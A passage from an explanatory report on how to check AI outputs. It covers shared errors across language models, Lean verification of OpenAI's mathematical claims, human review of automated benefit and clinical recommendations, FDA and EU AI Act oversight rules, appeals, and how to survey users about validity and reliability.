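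|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

When AI systems share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Two chatbots may agree all the time because one is little more than a copy of the other, yet a user might conclude that both are excellent.

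If the two chatbots in this example disagree, exactly one is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. The chance that the first chatbot's answer is right falls from 80% to 50%, so the owner of the firm has good reason to look further.

Agreement between two systems can be stronger evidence that they are right when a question has more than two possible answers, because two systems that are both wrong may choose different answers. With four options, the 94% would rise to 98% if the systems' errors were independent and the wrong answers were equally tempting.

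### How far language models share errors

Some wrong answers are often more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 systems were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of yes-or-no questions.

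The vote may have done poorly partly because it included weaker models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also argues that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, since at least one of fifteen random guesses among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Different companies' models can share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models tended to share errors more. If this holds for current models, someone who chooses the two best systems may get answers that are less independent than she expects.

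Overlap varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. In the tax example, it would be 4 ÷ 36 = 0.11 with independent errors and 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43 with partly shared ones. The comparison is rough because the science questions have more than two options, but it suggests that the choice of second system matters a lot.

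Shared errors can also come with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly from GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude settled on the same wrong answer, their repeated answers were also consistent, with average agreement of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. The sample was small, and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant in at least one comparison. Some shared errors may also be faults in the test, because models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

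### Second opinions and critiques in use

Users may not give a second opinion its mathematically correct weight. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, whether from another person or another AI model, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. When people could choose whether to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes avoided the increase in wrongly rejected recommendations.

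The first result is consistent with second opinions mostly making people more sceptical. Whether more scepticism helps depends on how often the system is right, as it did for the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A second opinion that agrees with the user's own wrong answer can also increase underreliance, as it did in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

A critique written by another model can be more useful than a bare verdict if it names something to check. If a second chatbot writes "the limit applies to any twelve months, so add up July to June as well", the owner of the firm can settle the matter herself, even if she trusts neither chatbot. The arguments for and against that Palod and colleagues tested came closest to this kind of critique, and the results were promising but uncertain.

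A critique that doesn't name anything to check is worth little more than a vote. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the proofs by a newer OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised a complete expert audit. This may be right, but it gives the expert no particular line to look at, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed to follow the proof.

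### What a mechanical test confirms

A mechanical test applies a fixed rule, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive or confident the AI was. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows. Suppose a chatbot writes a function that should add 20% tax to a price. A test might check that 50 becomes 60. A function that adds 10 to every price would pass that test but fail a second one that checks that 100 becomes 120. Passing both tests shows only that the function works for those two prices.

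Recalculating an answer, as the hospital's second dosing program did, works as a check only if it uses the right data and addresses the right question. A database lookup compares a claim with a record, such as the tax authority's table of thresholds. The table must be up to date, and the lookup must use the right row.

The bookkeeping program checked the wrong period. It correctly added up the invoices from January to December, which came to €74,000, but the law counts any twelve months. The firm's sales from the previous July to June came to €83,000, so the owner has to register.

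A test can run without the chatbot and still repeat its mistake if the chatbot chose what to test. If a model misreads a request, writes code to match its misreading and then writes the tests too, the code will pass. The owner would have a better check if someone else had first written down the condition the code must meet.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mechanical tests can confirm the most in mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, then supplies a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows by its rules. An accepted proof therefore confirms the formal statement without relying on the author's word, whether the author is a professor or a language model. The reader must still check that the author has not added extra assumptions or used the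 keyword "sorry", which leaves a step unproved.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

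Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because there was only one underlying mistake and about two-thirds of the solved problems had no Lean proof at the time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

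Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but writes "some" instead of "every" in the formal statement. Lean will then accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof. Real mistakes are subtler and are usually in the definitions. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a page for Google DeepMind's library of formally stated open problems, invites people to report and fix incorrect formal versions.

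Someone who knows the problem therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is 166 pages long. The company announced it in September 2026 as a solution to a $1 million prize problem, and a second model wrote the Lean version. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September its author could find no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had checked the code's assumptions and confirmed that its statements matched the prize problem. Lean's check was independent of OpenAI's model, but the public still had only the company's word that the claim Lean checked was the right one.

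### The written proof and the formal one

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 when x is 0. The model found the correct factors and wrote a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original proof.

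Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One bound claimed in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result is a weaker bound that requires five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

They also showed GPT-6 Astra the first of these passages and asked it to look for discrepancies. It named the page of the paper and the lines of code where they differ, so anyone can compare them. This critique is much more useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's warning about a hallucination, although the question had already told Astra which passage to examine.

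Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare a single statement with its formal version.

Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who needs only the final result can therefore rely on the code, once satisfied that it proves the right statement, but would still have to check any argument borrowed from the paper.

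## Review by the person who uses the recommendation

Explanations, sources and tests help only if somebody uses them before the recommendation takes effect. Suppose a city pays part of the rent for people on low incomes, and a program compares their claims with employers' wage records. It recommends stopping payments to one tenant, a cleaner, because she seems to have undeclared wages. A caseworker sees the recommendation on his screen above two buttons, "accept" and "reject".

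Reviewing a recommendation means checking it against evidence about the case before deciding, with a real possibility of deciding differently. Clicking "accept" only records a decision. One caseworker may check the name and dates in the wage record before clicking, while another may click after two seconds. The office's log will contain the same entry for both, so it can't show whether anybody reviewed the case.

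### Four conditions for review

A caseworker needs information, competence, time and the authority to refuse, and having three of these doesn't make up for lacking the fourth.

If the screen reads "undeclared wages, stop payment" but doesn't show the wage record, even an experienced caseworker with plenty of time and full power to reject the recommendation has nothing to compare it with. He can't find out whether the wages belong to someone else with the same name as the claimant.

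Now suppose the record is on the screen, but the caseworker started last week. The record shows a payment of €1,900 in March, marked as back pay for the previous year. Under the city's rules, back pay counts towards the year the person earned it, so the cleaner did nothing wrong. The caseworker reads the line correctly but doesn't know the rule.

A colleague who knows the rule may have 120 cases to finish in a six-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each, but checking a wage record takes five minutes.

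Another colleague has a lighter load and finds the mistake, but only her manager can reject a recommendation, and he sends her objections back unread. The cleaner still loses her rent money, even though the colleague reviewed the case as well as anyone could. The result may be much the same in an office where caseworkers can officially reject recommendations but have to justify every rejection at a weekly meeting.

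These four conditions make review possible, but a caseworker who meets them all may still decide, sometimes sensibly, that a check isn't worth the effort.

### When a check is worth its cost

The value of a check is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the cost of the error. Suppose 5% of the program's recommendations are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the office 200 minutes of phone calls, letters and repayments:

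0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes

A five-minute check is therefore worth making. If the program improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the average time saved falls to 0.01 × 0.8 × 200 = 1.6 minutes, and the same check takes more time than it saves.

This sum leaves out false alarms. Suppose the caseworker also wrongly rejects 2% of the right recommendations she checks, and each of those mistakes also takes 200 minutes to fix because the office has to recover the overpaid rent. With the weaker program, false alarms add 0.95 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.8 minutes of work per check. The net value of a check is then 4.2 minutes, so even the five-minute check takes longer than the time it saves. With the better program, false alarms add about 4 minutes per check and caught errors save 1.6, so checking would lose time even if the check itself took none.

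*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that users defer to a system more when its output is harder to corroborate, which agrees with the maze experiments. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was. In another study, people followed an unchanged system more when researchers gave them a higher accuracy figure for it. An exaggerated accuracy figure in a sales brochure could therefore reduce checking as much as a real improvement would.

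### Better systems and less checking

If users behave this way, they will check better systems less. That can be reasonable, since checks that find no errors help nobody, but it changes who gains from the improvement. When caseworkers check every recommendation from the weaker program, they miss one error in five, which leaves errors in 1% of all recommendations. The better program also gets 1% wrong when nobody checks it. The office therefore saves five minutes per case, but the tenants are no safer than before.

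The 200 minutes also include only the office's own losses, not those of a cleaner who falls behind with her rent while the office sorts out its mistake. If her losses were equivalent to another 800 minutes, a check would be worth 8 minutes even with the better program. An organisation that counts only its own losses will check too little whenever somebody else bears most of the harm.

An average error rate can also hide the cases that most need a check. Suppose 4% of tenants have two jobs, and the program is wrong about 20% of them but only 0.2% of everybody else, for an overall error rate of about 1%. A check on a tenant with two jobs is worth 32 minutes (0.2 × 0.8 × 200), and a check on anybody else is worth about 20 seconds. It would therefore be a mistake to check everyone equally or to check no one.

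Besides, the office knows the 1% figure only because somebody once checked. If the tax authority changes the format of its wage records, the error rate could rise tenfold without anyone noticing. Checking a small random sample of cases, whatever the formula recommends, would reveal the increase.

### Advice at once, on request or after disagreement

Designers can try to make review more effective by changing when the advice appears. If people see it at once, it may act as an anchor, pulling their judgement towards it. If it appears later, they can form their own view first, but then they do the whole task themselves and save little time.

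Kokje and colleagues compared these designs in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man's face, as a border guard does when checking a passport. The AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice at once for half of the pairs and could ask for it with the other half. They asked in only 26.5% of the cases where they could. Overall accuracy was about the same either way (p = .255). When the system was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask (p = .049), because they often didn't ask and made mistakes that the advice would have corrected. When the system was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but that difference wasn't significant.

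In the second, 77 people always saw the system's verdict but sometimes had to ask to see a figure for how similar the two faces were. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), so their doubts had some basis. But those who asked followed the verdict less even when it was right, and were less accurate. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the verdict when they were undecided, and for the figure when they already distrusted the verdict. They also mention a study by Papenkordt in which people who requested explanations instead followed the advice more, which reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

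In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without advice, some with advice shown immediately, and some with advice shown only if it contradicted their first answer, which they could then change. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions.

| Outcome | Advice at once | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
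| Made the system's mistake unaided and saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| Right in the end | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both designs did better than working alone, and the difference between them wasn't significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The first experiment weakly supports this, but the third doesn't. People rejected right advice less often when it came after a disagreement. They also accepted wrong advice less often, but only because they never saw it when they had already made the same mistake. If those cases are included, the system and the final answer were both wrong in 2.82% of decisions with delayed advice, compared with 2.12% with immediate advice.

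The conclusion seems to rest partly on how often people followed the advice they saw. In the delayed design, all that advice contradicted them, so they were bound to follow it less. The evidence on errors is also limited, because the system was wrong about only three pairs in each block of forty. Based on these results, the timing of advice changes which mistakes people make more than it changes how many they make.

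Timing might matter more where, unlike with two photographs, people can't see the whole case at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas. It reports a sign of overreliance. A doctor who hears "probably migraine" after two minutes may never ask the question that would have pointed to a different diagnosis.

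### Evidence without a verdict, and forced pauses

A program can also present evidence without a verdict. In the cleaner's case, the screen might show the €1,900 payment as a reason to stop her rent money, and the words "back pay" in the wage record as a reason not to. The caseworker then has to reach a conclusion, because there is no verdict to accept. Palod and colleagues showed a verdict alongside the arguments for and against, so their promising but uncertain result doesn't settle whether leaving the verdict out would help. But if a program is right 99% of the time, its verdict is valuable information, and a caseworker who weighs the evidence without it may do worse than the program.

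A forced pause locks the "accept" button for perhaps 30 seconds. This gives the caseworker more time per case only if the office also gives her fewer cases. With 120 cases a day, the pauses take up one of her six hours, which she has to make up elsewhere. She also may not use the pause to review the case.

The evidence for pauses by themselves is weak. Kokje and colleagues discuss a food-choice experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs meant to make people think before accepting advice, including an enforced wait. The designs reduced overreliance compared with explanations shown at once. But Buçinca and colleagues reported results for the designs combined, so the wait may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

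### Clinicians with wrong and right advice

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, and professionals might catch more errors. The clearest experimental estimate for professionals comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

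| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how much better the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a product that was wrong 12 times in 40 might soon lose its users' trust.

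*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals that does include a baseline. It reports that wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while right ones increased the probability of a correct decision tenfold. The tenfold increase must be in the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

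Neither study used advice from a language model. Fluent, confident text could plausibly make clinicians even more likely to accept an error, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no direct test of this among the studies it identified.

Physicians had the opposite problem with a language model that was mostly right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a large language model scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, and the difference wasn't significant. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians who could use it missed most of the possible gain.

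The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model poor questions and so never received it. Either way, the trial and the mammogram study together give reason not to simply tell clinicians to be more or less sceptical, because the radiologists needed to notice twelve bad suggestions while the physicians needed to make use of a model that outperformed them.

### Why an override rate means little alone

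Organisations often count overrides because the software records them automatically. Suppose two hospital wards each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and each ward overrides 10. Staff on North Ward correct all 10 errors. Staff on South Ward replace 10 right recommendations with wrong decisions and accept all 10 errors.

| | North Ward | South Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 10 | 10 |
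| Errors corrected | 10 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Right decisions in the end | 100 | 80 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two wards apart, and the same is true of the rate at which people follow advice. South Ward would have done better to accept every recommendation, because it would then have made 90 right decisions.

A rate of zero is just as hard to interpret, because the program may have made no mistakes or nobody may have looked for any. A sudden change in the rate is more useful, since it gives the manager a reason to investigate. To learn how well overrides identify the program's mistakes, she needs somebody who doesn't know what the ward decided to check a sample of recommendations, including ones the staff accepted, and judge which were right.

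### The US test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from US regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. It must also work from medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, and support the professional's judgement without replacing it.

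The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from 6 January. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

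The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking history and blood tests may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours is not. That seems sensible, because if the doctor can't check the recommendation at the bedside, the regulator should review the software beforehand.

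The FDA still hasn't defined a time-critical decision, as the law firm Covington points out in its commentary *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). At a public briefing on 11 March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail.

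At the same briefing, officials confirmed that a tool built on a large language model can pass if it sufficiently enables independent review. They had no specific advice on which usability tests would show this, though the FDA may ask for such evidence. The criterion therefore concerns what the developer intends and displays. A developer could supply everything on the FDA's list without finding out whether doctors catch wrong recommendations, and a hospital could give those doctors only three minutes per patient.

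Software that advises patients can't use the exemption. The FDA may go further for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that tools for patients may need stricter controls because people without medical expertise are less able to recognise errors. The discussion paper has no legal force. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that its purpose is to collect comments on 26 questions.

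Provider groups argued that doctors can't be the main safeguard. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that the groups want technology companies to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument has merit, even though they have an obvious interest in moving liability elsewhere. A doctor checking one recommendation against one patient can't discover that a tool does badly for patients over eighty, because that requires results from many patients.

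### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

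Those two articles explicitly cover information, competence and authority. Neither mentions time, although one could argue that a caseworker with three minutes per case lacks the necessary support.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to tell her clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This would help the cleaner, since decisions about public benefits are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

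An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

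### Appeals by affected persons

An appeal is a second kind of review, started by the person the decision is about. The cleaner may know at once something the caseworker could not have found in the file, such as that she left the job in January and the March payment was back pay. She also has a much stronger reason to look for the mistake than a caseworker with 119 other cases.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. European data protection authorities hold that an office can't avoid these duties by having a caseworker simply click "accept", because a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

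Appeals can't replace review by the caseworker. They come after the harm has begun, and nobody appeals against a mistake in her own favour. Many people with good grounds don't appeal. Suppose the office wrongly stops 100 tenants' payments, 20 of them appeal and 15 win. The office has corrected 15 of its 100 mistakes, and counting only successful appeals would miss the other 85.

Whoever hears the appeal needs the same four things as the caseworker, and the information should include something that the program didn't use. If the appeals officer runs the cleaner's file through the same program again, he will get the same answer, and the appeal won't have helped her.

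Appealing is also hard to do alone. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. She found that their ability to contest a decision depended on officials and third parties who could help them. In a later crowdsourced study, explanations and the chance to appeal made people see the process as fairer, but there was no clear evidence that human oversight did. A further study did find that human intervention improved perceived fairness, and that it mattered who made the decisions and where the data came from. These results all concern perceived fairness, so an office would also have to check how many of its mistakes the appeals correct.

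## Asking users whether output is valid, reliable and explainable

An organisation has to ask users what they think of a recommendation, because override logs and appeals mostly record what they did about it. Suppose a chain of garages gives its mechanics a program that reads a car's fault codes and recommends a part to replace. Head office wants to know whether the mechanics consider the recommendations valid, reliable and explainable. If it sends them a form with those three words, one mechanic may tick "valid" because the program starts up every morning, and another because her manager chose it.

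### NIST's conditions for asking

Under Measure 4.1, NIST suggests that organisations ask users about the output in settings where they can openly share their doubts. The questions should relate to where people use the system and for what tasks. Specialists in human factors and in the social side of technology should design and run the study, and the design should control for interviewers' and users' biases.

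The way users are asked can distort their answers. A mechanic may praise the program if the manager who bought it is in the room. If someone asks him about "the AI" in general, he may talk about chatbots he has read about instead of the Volkswagen he worked on last Tuesday. An interviewer who begins with "How much time has the program saved you?" is assuming that it saves time. NIST also suggests comparing what users report with the organisation's own measurements, and checking how well the methods of asking work.

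Measure 3.3 covers the channels that end users and affected people use to report problems and appeal outcomes. NIST suggests measuring how well error reporting works, how many people take part and how many know they can. Suppose mechanics sent in six error reports last month. Like an override rate, that number is hard to interpret on its own, since most mechanics may never have noticed the "report" button. If an audit of the same month's repairs finds 50 wrong recommendations, including those six, mechanics reported 12% of the errors.

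### Six ways to ask

Workplace interviews are good for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. An interviewer might learn that mechanics type in a false mileage because the program won't continue without a number. Yurrita Semperena's interviews about illegal holiday rentals showed that people needed help contesting decisions. But interviewees have to remember what they did and why, and they may give a more sensible reason than the real one.

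In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they use the system, so they rely less on memory. Kim and colleagues got the idea of testing how people respond to contradictions from their think-aloud sessions with ChatGPT. But people may be more careful than usual when a researcher is present.

A diary is a series of notes that a user makes soon after each case, usually over several weeks. It suits questions about reliability, since a single interview may reflect only a day when the program worked well. In *Talk2AI* (2026), a study that followed people over time, participants similarly answered five questions immediately after each ten-turn conversation with a language model. Diaries take effort, though, and a mechanic is most likely to skip an entry on a busy day, when the program may also cause the most trouble.

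Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, so researchers can compare groups or versions of a system. *APOLLO* (2024) tested warnings about fraudulent emails, with explanations written by a GPT model. Each participant completed eight questionnaires, two for each of four warnings. Researchers can therefore compare the warnings directly, but some participants may well be answering without much thought by the eighth questionnaire.

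Ratings inside the product, such as a thumbs up or down, take users almost no effort and apply to a particular output, but they rarely include a reason. A thumbs down from a mechanic could mean that the part was wrong, that it was out of stock or that the program was slow. If the buttons appear with the recommendation, the mechanic will probably press one before fitting the part and finding out whether it fixes the fault.

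Error reports give developers a specific case to investigate, but cover only errors that somebody noticed. Organisations can also invite outsiders to look for faults. For risks that are hard to measure, NIST suggests bug bounties, which reward people who find problems. Its references include a contest on algorithmic bias that Twitter announced in 2021.

### Questions that users can answer

Mechanics can answer questions about validity, reliability and explainability more usefully if each question concerns a recent case and something they could have observed.

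| Quality | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is the system valid? | Which part did the program recommend for the last car you finished? What was actually wrong with the car, and how did you find out? |
| Reliability | Is the system reliable? | In the past four weeks, how often did the program recommend different parts for cars with the same fault? Describe the latest case. |
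| Explainability | Did you understand the explanation? | The next car has the same fault codes but a new battery. What will the program recommend, and why? |

Asking users whether output is valid is useful only if they could know the answer. The mechanic is in a good position to know, since she fits the part and sees whether the fault disappears. She can still be wrong, because removing the old part may have reconnected a loose plug that was the real cause. The garage's receptionist, who passes the recommendation on to the customer, can say only whether it sounded convincing.

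Users need repeated experience with a program to judge its reliability. Suppose the program fails on one car in ten. A mechanic who has used it on three cars has a 73% chance of having seen no failures (0.9³), so her good opinion is weak evidence that it is reliable. After 30 cars, that chance falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰). The form should record how many cars each mechanic has used the program on, and over what period.

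Asking people whether they understood is a poor test of explainability, because people who have misunderstood usually don't know it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar of researchers who distinguish perceived from actual understanding. Researchers can measure perceived understanding by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave", but to measure actual understanding they have to test what people know. Stumpf and colleagues recommend doing both, to find out whether people's sense of understanding is justified. They also recommend examining the answers to each test question separately, because some questions are harder than others.

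They describe three levels of understanding that such a test could cover: what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case. A mechanic might be able to repeat the recommendation and the printed reason without knowing what a different battery would change. How deep her understanding needs to be depends on her job. Most drivers can operate a car without knowing how its engine works, and a mechanic may likewise need to know when the program goes wrong but not how its makers trained it.

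In a prediction test, an experienced mechanic may predict the program's recommendation correctly because she knows which part the car needs, without understanding the program. The test should therefore include some cases that the program is known to get wrong. If she predicts those mistakes, she has learned something about the program.

### The validity and reliability of a questionnaire

A questionnaire is a measuring instrument, so it has its own validity and reliability, separate from those of the program it covers. How well it is written affects how accurately it measures users' opinions, whether the program is excellent or terrible.

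Content validity is how well the items (the individual questions or statements) cover what researchers want to measure, without covering other things. Experts usually judge this by reading the items. Construct validity is how far the scores behave as they should if they measure what researchers intend. For example, trust scores should be higher for a better system, rise and fall with scores on other trust questionnaires, and have little to do with how tiring the task was. Two kinds of reliability are internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to different items correlate, and stability, which means that people give similar answers a week later if nothing has changed.

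Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) carried out several of these checks in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*. They used generative AI to write items about trust and distrust, then had 10 experts judge the content and 30 laypeople check that the items made sense. Then 385 people in the UK received AI advice about symptoms in a made-up scenario and completed the questionnaire. The researchers had used expert ratings to choose the final ten items from 28, which makes it less impressive that the experts considered nearly all ten relevant.

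The evidence for construct validity is more informative. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.67 with scores on an older questionnaire about trust in automated systems (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their correlations with reading flow and mental effort were below 0.25. So the newer questionnaire seems to measure something close to trust, not merely whether people found the advice easy to read.

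### Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with k items:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, respondents' totals will be far apart, and alpha will be close to 1. If the items are unrelated, high and low ratings will tend to cancel out, and alpha will be close to 0.

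Suppose four mechanics rate three statements from 1 to 5.

| Mechanic | "The recommendations are accurate" | "The recommendations are correct" | "I can tell when a recommendation is wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each item has a variance of 1, and the totals have a variance of 5:

α = 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 3 ÷ 5) = 0.6

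Many researchers would consider this too low. Head office could raise it by replacing the third statement with "The recommendations are right", which the mechanics would presumably rate the same as the first two. The totals would then be 12, 12, 6 and 6, with a variance of 9, and alpha would be 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 3 ÷ 9) = 1, the maximum. But all three statements would then mean the same thing, and none would cover whether mechanics notice errors.

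Published questionnaires can have the same problem. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale and reported alphas of 0.94 and 0.95 for its two parts. It also noted that some items overlapped heavily in meaning, such as one about whether the AI cares about our well-being and another about whether it is sincerely concerned with people's problems. The scale's theory treats benevolence and integrity as separate qualities, but people's ratings of the two were almost indistinguishable (a correlation of 0.966).

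A questionnaire can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 for a twelve-item trust scale, although an analysis of the same answers divided the items into two groups. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items are about trust, since ten questions about the colour of the screen could have one too.

### Questionnaires about trust

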